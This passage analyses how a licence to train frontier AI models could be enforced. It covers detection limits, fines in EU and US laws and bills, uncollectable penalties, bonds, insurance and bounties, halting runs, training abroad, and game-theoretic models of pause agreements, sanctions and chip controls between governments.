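A more basic objection is that training will eventually become too cheap to police. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule, and that catching them would require more and more surveillance as costs fell. They note that training an image classifier to the same level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also cite Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, which took 384 A100 chips and 60 days to train, at a cost they put at under $1 million.

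If the computing needed for a given level of capability fell as fast as it did for image classifiers, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 2,300 in seven years. Satellites would probably miss a data centre that small.

The usual reply is that a licence should apply only to the most powerful models. Falcon's developer, for example, wouldn't have needed a licence under any scheme with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because its chips could have performed at most about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 60 days, one-sixteenth of that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a rule might be more feasible. But they argue that governments would still need extraordinary powers to enforce it if some capable developers refused to comply, and that it would gain a few years at most.

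Since 2023, matching an old model has become cheaper, while building a leading one has become more expensive. Astral Codex Ten says that the price of a chip's computing power falls by 30% a year, which would cut the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing by five-sixths in five years. It also says that the latest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cost over $100 million to train, at least a hundred times Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for Falcon. Epoch AI projects that, if trends hold, the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, and nobody could hide a site of that size for long.

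So the reply works if the danger comes from being first to reach a new level of capability. The authority can raise the threshold as the frontier advances, and the runs that need a licence will remain large and easy to spot. But if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the reply fails, because the threshold would have to fall as methods improved, until it covered sites that no search could reliably find.

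The gap may be short for some capabilities. Astral Codex Ten expects open-weight models to match Mythos, which Anthropic has kept from the public, within 6 to 12 months if trends hold, even less time than Narayanan and Kapoor allowed. A licence could still be useful if the authority or the developer spent those months preparing defences, but it couldn't keep the capability scarce indefinitely.

Astral Codex Ten responds to concerns about surveillance by comparing the tracking of AI chips to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most people notice nothing. The comparison is fair as long as dangerous training needs specialised chips from a few factories. Plan A assumes that this won't last, because once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.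 Astral Codex Ten expects this problem to become pressing within a few decades, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would gain a few years at most.

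## Can a penalty be large enough, and would it be collected?

Proving that a developer trained without a licence deters others only if the penalty is large enough and they expect to pay it. In the earlier example, a developer that could have bought a licence saves $2.2 billion by evading (the licence price and compliance cost, minus the cost of concealment). A developer that was refused a licence gains $9.7 billion. Most fines in existing AI laws are a tiny fraction of either amount, and they punish other offences, because no law yet requires a licence to train.

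### Fines in current laws and bills

The EU's AI Act has the largest fines. Under *Article 101*, which covers general-purpose models, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for intentional or negligent offences, such as breaking one of the Act's duties, giving the Commission misleading answers, or refusing to let officials evaluate a model. For a secret training run above 10^25 FLOP, the nearest offence would be failing to notify the Commission.

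California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for developers with revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's database of AI legislation, 2025). A developer can be penalised for missing or false safety documents, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking its own published safety framework.

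New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and punishes similar failures with up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, also contains the clause closest to a licensing rule, which bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. But the statement mainly lists the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day, which would take about 6,000 years to add up to a saving of $2.2 billion.

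In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The bill would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). That cost was to be calculated at average cloud prices. The fines would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

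The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one of the five that would punish development itself, and its heaviest penalties are dissolution and prison rather than fines. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes a "corporate death penalty", under which a court could force a company to dissolve and give up its charter. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

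| Law or bill | Largest fine | Share of a $2.2 billion saving | Would it cover an unlicensed run that had done no harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 95%, if turnover is $70 billion | Only through a related duty, such as notification |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.05% | Only through false or missing documents |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.05%, then 0.14% | Only through false or missing documents, or through a missing disclosure statement, at $1,000 a day |
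| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | 2%, then 7%, if the run used $500 million of computing | Only if it posed an imminent threat |
| Sanders–Casar bill (in committee) | Fines, plus forfeiture and dissolution | Depends on what the company owns | Yes, during the pause or if it broke the ban |

A $1 million fine can't deter a developer that saves $2.2 billion, even if the authority catches every offender. The authority would have to prove 2,200 separate violations to recover the saving. Under SB 1047, a first fine would have reached $2.2 billion only for a training run that used $22 billion of computing. Even a fine equal to the whole cost of a $500 million run would be less than a quarter of the saving.

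The EU's fine comes much closer. For a developer with an annual turnover of $70 billion (an invented figure), a 3% fine is $2.1 billion, just short of the saving even if detection is certain. At a detection probability of 0.3, the expected fine is only $630 million. If the developer also forfeited a model worth $4 billion, the total penalty would be $6.1 billion, which would deter the company at any detection probability above about 0.36.

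The maximum could also be much lower than $2.1 billion, because it depends on the previous year's turnover. A company whose turnover was $20 billion last year and is now running at $70 billion a year would pay at most $600 million. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* interprets the clause as referring to the turnover of the whole corporate group. A small AI laboratory owned by a group with $400 billion in sales would then face a fine of up to $12 billion for the same run.

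Lawmakers have tended to reduce these fines before passing the bills. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that amendments cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that the governor pressed for much lower limits. A $1 million limit may be reasonable for filing an incident report late, but in a licensing law it would not deter developers from training without a licence.

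### Companies that can't pay

A $30 billion fine has no more effect than a $1 billion fine on a company with only $1 billion in assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, a term associated with Steven Shavell. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists it among the distortions that weaken liability, because a company that couldn't pay for all the damage it might do bears only part of the risk.

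A penalty deters evasion only if qA is at least as large as the gain from evading, where q is the probability of detection and A is the most the authority can take from the developer, including the model. If q is 0.3, A must be at least $7.3 billion for a developer that could have bought a licence, and $32.3 billion for one that was refused.

A start-up can hold less than these amounts even if it has wealthy backers. Suppose it has $500 million left in the bank after an unlicensed training run. Its investors would have put in another $2.5 billion for a licence and compliance. Since the start-up didn't get a licence, they kept that money, and a court normally can't take it from them. The table compares the start-up with a large company and a shell company when the law sets the fine at $3.3 billion and the model is worth $4 billion.

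| Developer | Fine collected | Model forfeited | Expected penalty at q = 0.3 | Gain from evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $3.3 billion | $4 billion | $2.2 billion | None |
| Start-up with $500 million left | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $1.35 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Shell company that has passed the model to its owners | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.2 billion |

Raising the fine to $30 billion would change only the first row. Current laws are also lenient towards small companies. A start-up with no sales would pay at most €15 million under the AI Act, and one without large affiliates would face no penalties under SB 53.

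SB 1047 would have partly addressed the problem of shell companies. Courts would have disregarded the legal separation between affiliated companies that had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability, if the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties. A licensing law could use the same rule to make a parent company pay. The rule would work less well against an investor or customer who was not an affiliate but had secretly agreed to take the model.

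The authority may also be able to collect less from a large company than its valuation suggests. Investors may value a developer at $500 billion because they expect its models to make money for many years. If the authority deletes the developer's best model and bars it from training another, much of that value disappears before the company pays the fine. The authority could let the company pay over several years or accept new shares instead of cash. Issuing shares would make the existing owners poorer without using the company's cash, but the authority would then own part of a company it regulates, which creates a conflict of interest.

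### Fines that courts and governments won't impose

Courts may reduce a fine even if the company could pay it. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

This requirement conflicts with the usual way to make up for poor detection, which is to raise the penalty. If the authority punishes only one evader in ten, a developer that saves $2.2 billion must face a penalty of $22 billion. A judge might reasonably ask why a company should pay ten times what it saved because inspectors failed to catch others. The best reply is that a developer that hides its chips is partly responsible for the low detection rate. That supports a large multiple for deliberate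 concealment, but not for a licensed developer that kept accurate records and misunderstood the threshold. The authority could also defend a large fine if it had credible evidence of how much harm the run might do.

A government may also decide against ruining a major developer, because hospitals, banks and the government itself might rely on the company's models and thousands of people might work there. Trout uses "charity hazard" to describe how a likely bailout limits what a company can lose. Both SB 53 and SB 1047 make exceptions where their rules would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with the federal government, so lawmakers have already considered the government's position as a customer.

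Suppose the law sets a total penalty of $32.3 billion, just enough to deter the refused developer at a detection probability of 0.3. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the government would settle for $2 billion instead, its expected penalty falls from $9.7 billion to about $5.1 billion, and its expected gain from evading is about $4.6 billion.

A smaller penalty may therefore deter more than a larger one if the government is more likely to impose it. At the same detection probability, an $8 billion penalty that the government will certainly impose has an expected cost of $2.4 billion, enough to deter a developer that could have bought a licence. A $30 billion penalty that it would impose on only one convicted developer in five has an expected cost of $1.8 billion, which isn't enough. The authority could make its threats more credible by planning in advance how to keep a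 company's services running without its current owners. For example, it could transfer the company's licensed models to new operators so that customers kept their access. The government would then be less afraid to punish a company that many people depend on.

### Alternatives to fines

Since fines are hard to collect, most proposals also threaten developers with something else. These measures affect different parts of the expected penalty, q(F + L):

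| Measure | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the model | Raises L | The developer keeps a copy or has already profited |
| Exclusion from the market | Raises L | The developer uses the model internally or lies about its size |
| Loss of chips or future licences | Raises L | The developer has enough chips or never expected a licence |
| Prison and professional bans | Add a personal loss, and may raise or lower q | Prosecutors can't prove who was responsible |
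| A bond posted in advance | Makes F collectable | An undeclared developer never posts one |
| Compulsory insurance | May raise q and help pay for harm | Cover for fines weakens F, and insurers may inspect badly |
| Rewards for informants | Raise q | Few people know, or the reward attracts false reports |
| Fine-insured bounties | Raise q and make F collectable | Insurers may refuse cover or help hide violations |

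Deletion works best against a developer that needs to run the model on its own servers. If the developer has published the model's parameters, deleting its own copy achieves little. Even if it hasn't published them, an employee can copy the parameters onto portable drives, and inspectors can't prove that no other copy exists.

An authority could exclude an unlicensed model from the market without finding every copy. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government database of frontier models, with registration enforced mainly through injunctions and a requirement that businesses use only registered models. Fines based on turnover would be a backup. The scheme deliberately excludes licensing and applies before a model's release, not before training. But a licensing authority could require the same check, making a bank or cloud provider confirm a model's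 licence before using it.

Exclusion from the market would work even against a start-up with no money, because it would take away future sales. If exclusion cost a caught developer $8 billion in future profits, the expected loss at a detection probability of 0.3 would be $2.4 billion, more than the $2.2 billion saving, even without a fine. But a developer could claim that its model came from a run below the threshold, and customers would have no way to check. It could also keep the model private and use it to trade shares or speed up its own research.

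In the United States, a federal power to block models may come before a licence to train them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could remove the California and New York fines.

Barring an offender from future licences deters some developers much more than others. In the six-developer auction, the winners gain $3 billion, $2 billion and $1 billion a year from their licences, so a three-year ban would cost the leading developer $9 billion. A ban would cost the fourth developer nothing, because it loses the auction anyway, yet it is the developer most tempted to train without a licence. Threatening to cut off its chip supply would deter it more, unless it had already bought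 enough chips for several runs.

### Prison and professional bans

Prison can deter people even if their company has no assets. Tom's Guide reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would allow sentences of up to 20 years for company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law. MeriTalk compares these sentences to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Wilkins, the bill would also bar some employees from the industry for ten years.

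The main difficulty is proving who knew what. Executives could leave the details to subordinates and later say they had assumed the run was licensed. SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance. A licensing law could require a named executive to certify the compute used in every large run. Prosecutors could then compare the signed figure with the data centre's records. An executive who would be the obvious suspect might also refuse to sign, which could prevent the violation.

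Heavy personal penalties can also make violations harder to detect and punish. Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones, so some developers that would have paid a fine might escape conviction. Engineers who helped with an unlicensed run might stay silent because reporting it would expose them to prison. The law could encourage them to report by granting immunity to the first participant who came forward, except perhaps the person who ordered the run. Each participant would then worry that a colleague would report the run first.

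### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. It solves the collection problem for developers that post one, because the authority already holds the money. But borrowing $3.3 billion at 8% for a two-year bond would cost a developer about $530 million if the deposit earned no interest. That would more than double the $500 million compliance cost in the earlier example and reduce what developers would pay for a licence. A bond requirement would also favour large companies, which can borrow more easily.

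A bond attached to the licence would deter licensed developers from exceeding their limits or secretly carrying out a second run, but it would not deter a developer that trains without a licence, such as a refused applicant, because that developer never posts the bond. The authority could instead require a bond from anyone who buys or rents enough chips for a run above the threshold, which would cover all but undeclared chips. It would return the bond once the buyer or renter had accounted for how the chips were used.

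Insurance would cost less to hold than a bond. An insurer could inspect a developer's data centres, charge more for poor records and refuse to cover a company it didn't trust. Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm in this way, but only if their monitoring outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

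The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout notes that supporters point to insurers that have enforced private safety codes and audited their customers, while critics point to insurers that have charged too little to win business or helped customers avoid liability by hiding information. Trout would therefore require cover only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer or from a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures. Members of a mutual would have a reason to watch one another, because each would help pay for a disaster caused by another. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure itself.

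Accident insurance must not cover fines for deliberate evasion. If an insurer paid the $3.3 billion fine and could not recover it from the developer, the developer would have much less reason to obey. An ordinary policy should therefore exclude unlicensed training, and it would help enforcement mainly through the insurer's inspections. But a developer might still insure its declared data centres without telling the insurer about a secret one.

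### Rewards and fine-insured bounties

An employee who reports an unlicensed run may lose their job, friends and shares in the company. SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation but pays them nothing. Its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, although others can rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments removed contractors, who may run much of a data centre, from the bill's protections.

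Larger penalties can make employees less willing to talk. Legal protection alone is little help to an engineer whose $20 million of shares would become worthless if the company were dissolved. A reward of a tenth of a $5 billion fine would easily make up for that loss, but a tenth of what a shell company can pay would not. The government may therefore need to guarantee the reward from licence revenue, whether or not it collects the fine.

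Under a fine-insured bounty, whoever proves a violation receives the fine, and anyone with enough compute for a licensable run must carry insurance that pays the fine if the developer can't. The insurer then recovers what it can from the developer. If an insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of paying a $3.3 billion fine and recovering nothing, it has to charge at least $66 million a year. It might charge less if the developer accepts inspections or the owners pledge their own property. Pledges also stop the developer from treating the insurance as protection against punishment.

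The scheme could fail in several ways:

- A developer with undeclared chips may buy no insurance, which leaves nobody to pay the fine.
- An insurer may be unable to cover a fine large enough to deter a refused applicant. In the earlier example that fine was $28.3 billion.
- Before a run starts, the insurer wants to prevent it. Once the run is under way, the insurer saves billions if nobody finds out, so it has a reason to help hide the evidence.
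- If the fine rises with the size of the run, an informant earns more by waiting until the run is nearly complete.

The law could punish insurers that concealed violations, and it could pay informants more for early reports. The bonus for reporting early might have to be larger than the extra money from fines that the informant would collect by waiting.

### Stopping a run in progress

The threat of a penalty can prevent some runs even if the penalty would be imposed years later. But it won't stop a developer that has nothing to lose or believes it is about to win a race. If the resulting model is dangerous, the harm may begin before the case reaches court, even if the developer never sells the model. To prevent that harm, the authority would have to stop the run while it was still in progress.

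The regulator may have little time to act, since a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Before the European Commission can fine a company under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, it must present its preliminary findings and give the company a chance to respond. That procedure is sensible for a fine, but a training run could easily finish before the procedure does.

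An emergency order to pause training would need a lower standard of proof. A lower standard would be risky for a multibillion-dollar fine, but a mistaken pause is much less expensive. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so a lawful run can resume from the last copy. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a one-week pause would waste about $34 million. The delay could cost more in a close race, but it would still do far less damage than wrongly deleting the model, and the government could compensate the developer.

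The authority would also need the legal power to pause training. A company that ignored a suspension order under the FRONTIER Act could face civil or criminal penalties, WLRN reports. But officials could issue such an order only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which they might struggle to show before a model was finished. A licensing law could avoid this problem by letting officials order a temporary pause solely because a company had no licence.

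Finally, somebody has to be able to turn off the right chips. Wilkins reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would give the secretary of the new department complete access to AI companies' data centres. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training promptly. But AGORA's text limits the fine for an operator's first violation to $50,000, which is trivial beside a $500 million contract. An operator that ignored an order to stop should face a penalty closer to the developer's, and the authority should test the shutdown procedure in advance.

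If the developer owns the data centre, it may refuse to stop the training run. Officials could order the electricity company to disconnect the site, but this wouldn't work if the site generated its own power. Police might then have to enter the building. They would also need to secure the saved copies of the model, or the developer could continue the run elsewhere.

Stopping runs can't replace penalties. Suppose the authority stops 30% of unlicensed runs halfway through and does nothing else. A developer is refused a licence for a run that would be worth $10 billion and cost $500 million in computing. If it trains anyway, it loses $250 million if it is stopped, but its average profit is still about $6.6 billion. After being stopped, it could also try again.

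## What deters a government, or a developer abroad?

A licensing authority could catch every unlicensed run in its own country and still not control who trains frontier models. A developer can train in a country that requires no licence and sell the model back home. A government can train a model itself, and no court can fine it. Domestic penalties don't apply to either, but both may still fear losing customers or chips, or what another government would do in response.

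### Training abroad

According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), moving a finished model from one country to another is trivial, even if the countries have different laws about training it.

Let B be the extra cost of training abroad, such as moving staff and securing an unfamiliar data centre. If the developer can then sell the model freely, it gains V − B, where V is still the gain over a smaller model. A licensed run at home yields V − P − K. The developer therefore buys a licence only if

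P ≤ B − K.

The detection probability doesn't appear, because training abroad breaks no law. Suppose B is $1.2 billion for each of the six developers in the earlier auction and compliance costs $500 million. None will pay more than $700 million for a licence, so the price drops to that from $3 billion, and the three developers without licences train abroad. The price and the number of runs are the same as when the domestic detection probability was 0.1, even though the authority here catches every offender at home.

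AI companies often warn that regulation will drive development abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that "regulatory arbitrage" will move it to countries with little oversight. The paper doubts this, and calls the idea of China as a "wild west" for AI largely a myth. Such warnings are weak evidence, because a company gains from threatening to leave even if it would stay. Its decision would depend on how much it would lose by going.

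The authority can increase that loss by barring unlicensed models from its market. Let s be the share of the run's value that depends on customers there. Training abroad then yields (1 − s)V − B, and the ceiling on what the developer will pay for a licence rises to B + sV − K. With B still at $1.2 billion, the auction changes as follows:

| Share of value lost by exclusion | Licence price | Runs | Runs abroad | Auction revenue |
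|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 billion | 6 | 3 | $2.1 billion |
| 50% | $2.45 billion | 5 | 2 | $7.35 billion |
| 60% | $2.8 billion | 4 | 1 | $8.4 billion |
| 70% | $3 billion | 3 | 0 | $9 billion |

A very large market might therefore protect the value of its licences, but a small country acting alone could not. The authority could also bar all of an offender's products. If it barred only the large model, the developer could keep selling a smaller one there and would lose only the extra profit from the large one.

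A company already based abroad is harder to influence because it has no moving costs. It would buy a $3 billion licence only if access to the market added at least $3.5 billion to the value of its training run.

### Conditions on foreign models

Several existing laws apply based on where people use a product, not where the company is. California's AI laws cover any company whose systems are available to the state's residents, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. This is partly to prevent circumvention, according to a passage of the Act quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

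The closest precedent for a training licence is an EU copyright rule, because it depends on how the developer trained the model. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, part of the AI Act's preamble, any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU should respect copyright owners' refusals to let developers use their work, wherever the training took place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the rule is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in the EU by applying lower standards elsewhere. A European Parliament report goes further and proposes banning non-compliant models from the EU market. The report has no legal force, and *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) leaves open whether such a ban would be compatible with World Trade Organization rules.

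A more basic objection is that copyright is territorial, so local law governs training abroad even if the developer later releases the model in Europe, as MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) points out. A licensing law could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating only the sale. It would keep unlicensed models off the market whether or not the foreign training run was legal.

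The authority has no inspectors abroad, but it could refuse entry to any advanced model whose developer won't hand over its training records. It would still need some way to tell whether the records were genuine.

Excluding a developer from the market does little to deter it if it keeps its model private, whether it works at home or abroad. A foreign government might also pay for the work of a developer abroad. Exclusion does more to protect the price of a licence than to protect the public, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon threatens the licensing country even if nobody sells it there.

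Chip controls can prevent the training run itself. In the example, if refusing to supply chips raised B to $3.5 billion, the licence price would return to $3 billion without any ban on sales. The black-market premium described earlier, about $2 billion on 100,000 chips, would raise B only to $3.2 billion, so the fourth developer would still gain $300 million by going abroad. The developer might also avoid the premium by renting chips already in the host country, unless that country's government cooperates with the controls.

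### An agreement between two governments

Now suppose that two governments have agreed to stop, and one of them secretly continues. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop making their models more capable while continuing safety research. Each country's payoff depends on what both of them do:

| The country | Its rival | The country's payoff |
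|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 2.5 |
| Advances secretly | Doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these numbers from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control is worth 4, split equally between the two countries unless one breaks out alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

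Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring can change this. Suppose it detects a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month, and the rival has w months in which a response would still work. The chance of a timely finding is

1 − e^(−mw).

After a timely finding, the rival restarts its programme and both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 by waiting.

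The agreement has to meet two conditions. The first is that monitoring must deter a breakout. Breaking out gains a country 0.7 if it works, but a timely response reduces its payoff by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. The expected loss must be at least as large as the gain:

2.2(1 − e^(−mw)) ≥ 0.7.

A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a government. The government makes the same comparison as a company weighing its saving against the expected penalty, q(F + L), except that a resumed race replaces the fine. A legislature can raise a fine, but neither government can set how much damage a race does. The country that responds also ends up worse off than under the agreement.

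The second condition is that monitoring must not reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times the number of findings per month. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings per month. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires only 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average.

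This level of monitoring removes the incentive to cheat but doesn't make cheating hard. A government that tries to break out still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings per month, more than three times what either country would accept. Even with the most monitoring they would accept, a breakout at the start has about an even chance of success. The agreement therefore relies heavily on both governments correctly calculating whether cheating is worthwhile, and on neither valuing victory much more than Gan assumes.

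### Why the response window shrinks

The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, although it is only six months behind. At first, about four-fifths of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source dries up as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and computing capacity doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore catches up faster:

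| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Through month 18.9, the window is at least 6.9 months, which is long enough that both conditions can hold. After that, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. The planned pause lasts 36 months, so cooperation stops being worthwhile about halfway through.

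A fixed deadline for detection fails for the same reason. Ten months is soon enough to find a secret programme that begins at the start of the pause, but one that begins in month 12 will have overtaken the leader before inspectors find it.

Gan assumes the payoffs, and says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control. The 32% figure depends entirely on the payoffs for cooperation, breakout and a race. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the required chance of detection would rise to 50%.

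The date depends on the payoffs too, and on several other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cooperation is supportable through |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing capacity doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing as the leader | Never |
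| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

The prediction that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of these dates. It assumes only that secret programmes can draw on more computing as the pause goes on, while the models themselves stay the same. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove the cause, which is an argument for limiting both training and hardware production.

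Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it. In the same simulation, a leader that doesn't respond for the full 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. If reaching that level first is what counts, the follower gains little by breaking out, and the shrinking window is less of a threat to the agreement.

The threat to restart is another weak point. The 40% risk of catastrophe in a race is milder than the 80% that Gan's simulation produces. With the simulated risks, the leader would rather wait than race, so the follower has nothing to fear from detection. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but cooperation can then be supported only until month 10.4. People who want a pause also weaken the threat to resume a race when they persuade governments that a race would be fatal.

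Even if both conditions hold, both governments racing remains a stable outcome in the model, because each would still race if it expected the other to.

### Sanctions and military force

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose much heavier penalties than a resumed race. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in effect a training licence from both governments.

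A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and could still be targeted afterwards.

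The heavier the penalty, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter a government. In Gan's example, a government that is caught ends up with 1.0, and a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. If it ended up with −1 instead, a 17% chance would be enough.

But these penalties are least credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council can act only by consensus, so each could block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own sites. The draft lets a member strike without the council's approval, so the remaining deterrent is a threat by one nuclear power to attack another. A government that thought a strike might start a nuclear war could well prefer to wait, and its rival would know that.

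Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to use limited force. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so these cases make the threat of force more credible against smaller countries than against China or the United States. The draft's commentary concedes that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

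Time is also short, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold in about seven hours. In the five days allowed for an explanation, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Building a superintelligence would take much more than crossing the threshold, so the other side might still have time to act. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could make a breakout take a decade or more, but they chose to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

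### Withholding chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes trade restrictions instead of force. Members of its proposed Secure Chips Agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country unless it complied with the safeguards of a new international agency. The agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. A country that came back into compliance could buy chips again.

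This penalty is far easier to carry out than an air strike, because the suppliers only have to stop selling. The essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which Belfield counts as allies. Belfield also argues that countries can't escape the penalty by stockpiling chips, since each generation is soon out of date. The penalty would work well against what Belfield calls "compute havens", countries that attract developers by requiring no licence, because a haven without new chips would soon have little to offer them.

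The scheme is a much weaker deterrent for the countries most able to train a dangerous model. The United States leads the export controls and is unlikely to cut itself off from chips. China was already subject to the controls when Belfield wrote in 2024, so a threat to withhold the same chips would have added no further penalty. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. The later American plan to sell China certain chips would give it something to lose, but would also leave it with more chips to use if it broke the agreement.

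Belfield's point about stockpiles holds for a country that wants to stay competitive for years, but not for a government planning a single breakout, which needs only the chips it already has. Gan simulates a similar constraint by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity. The follower then takes 13.3 months to catch a halted leader instead of 12. Halving the rate at which the leader's ideas spread lengthens that to 14.9 months. By this measure, protecting research secrets delays the follower more than restricting chips does, although this depends on Gan's assumptions about how much the follower learns from the leader.

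Belfield also expects smuggling, attempts to build rival chip industries, and resentment in countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective rules for frontier AI. Belfield judges smuggling to be fairly small, but the estimates described earlier suggest that this is too optimistic.

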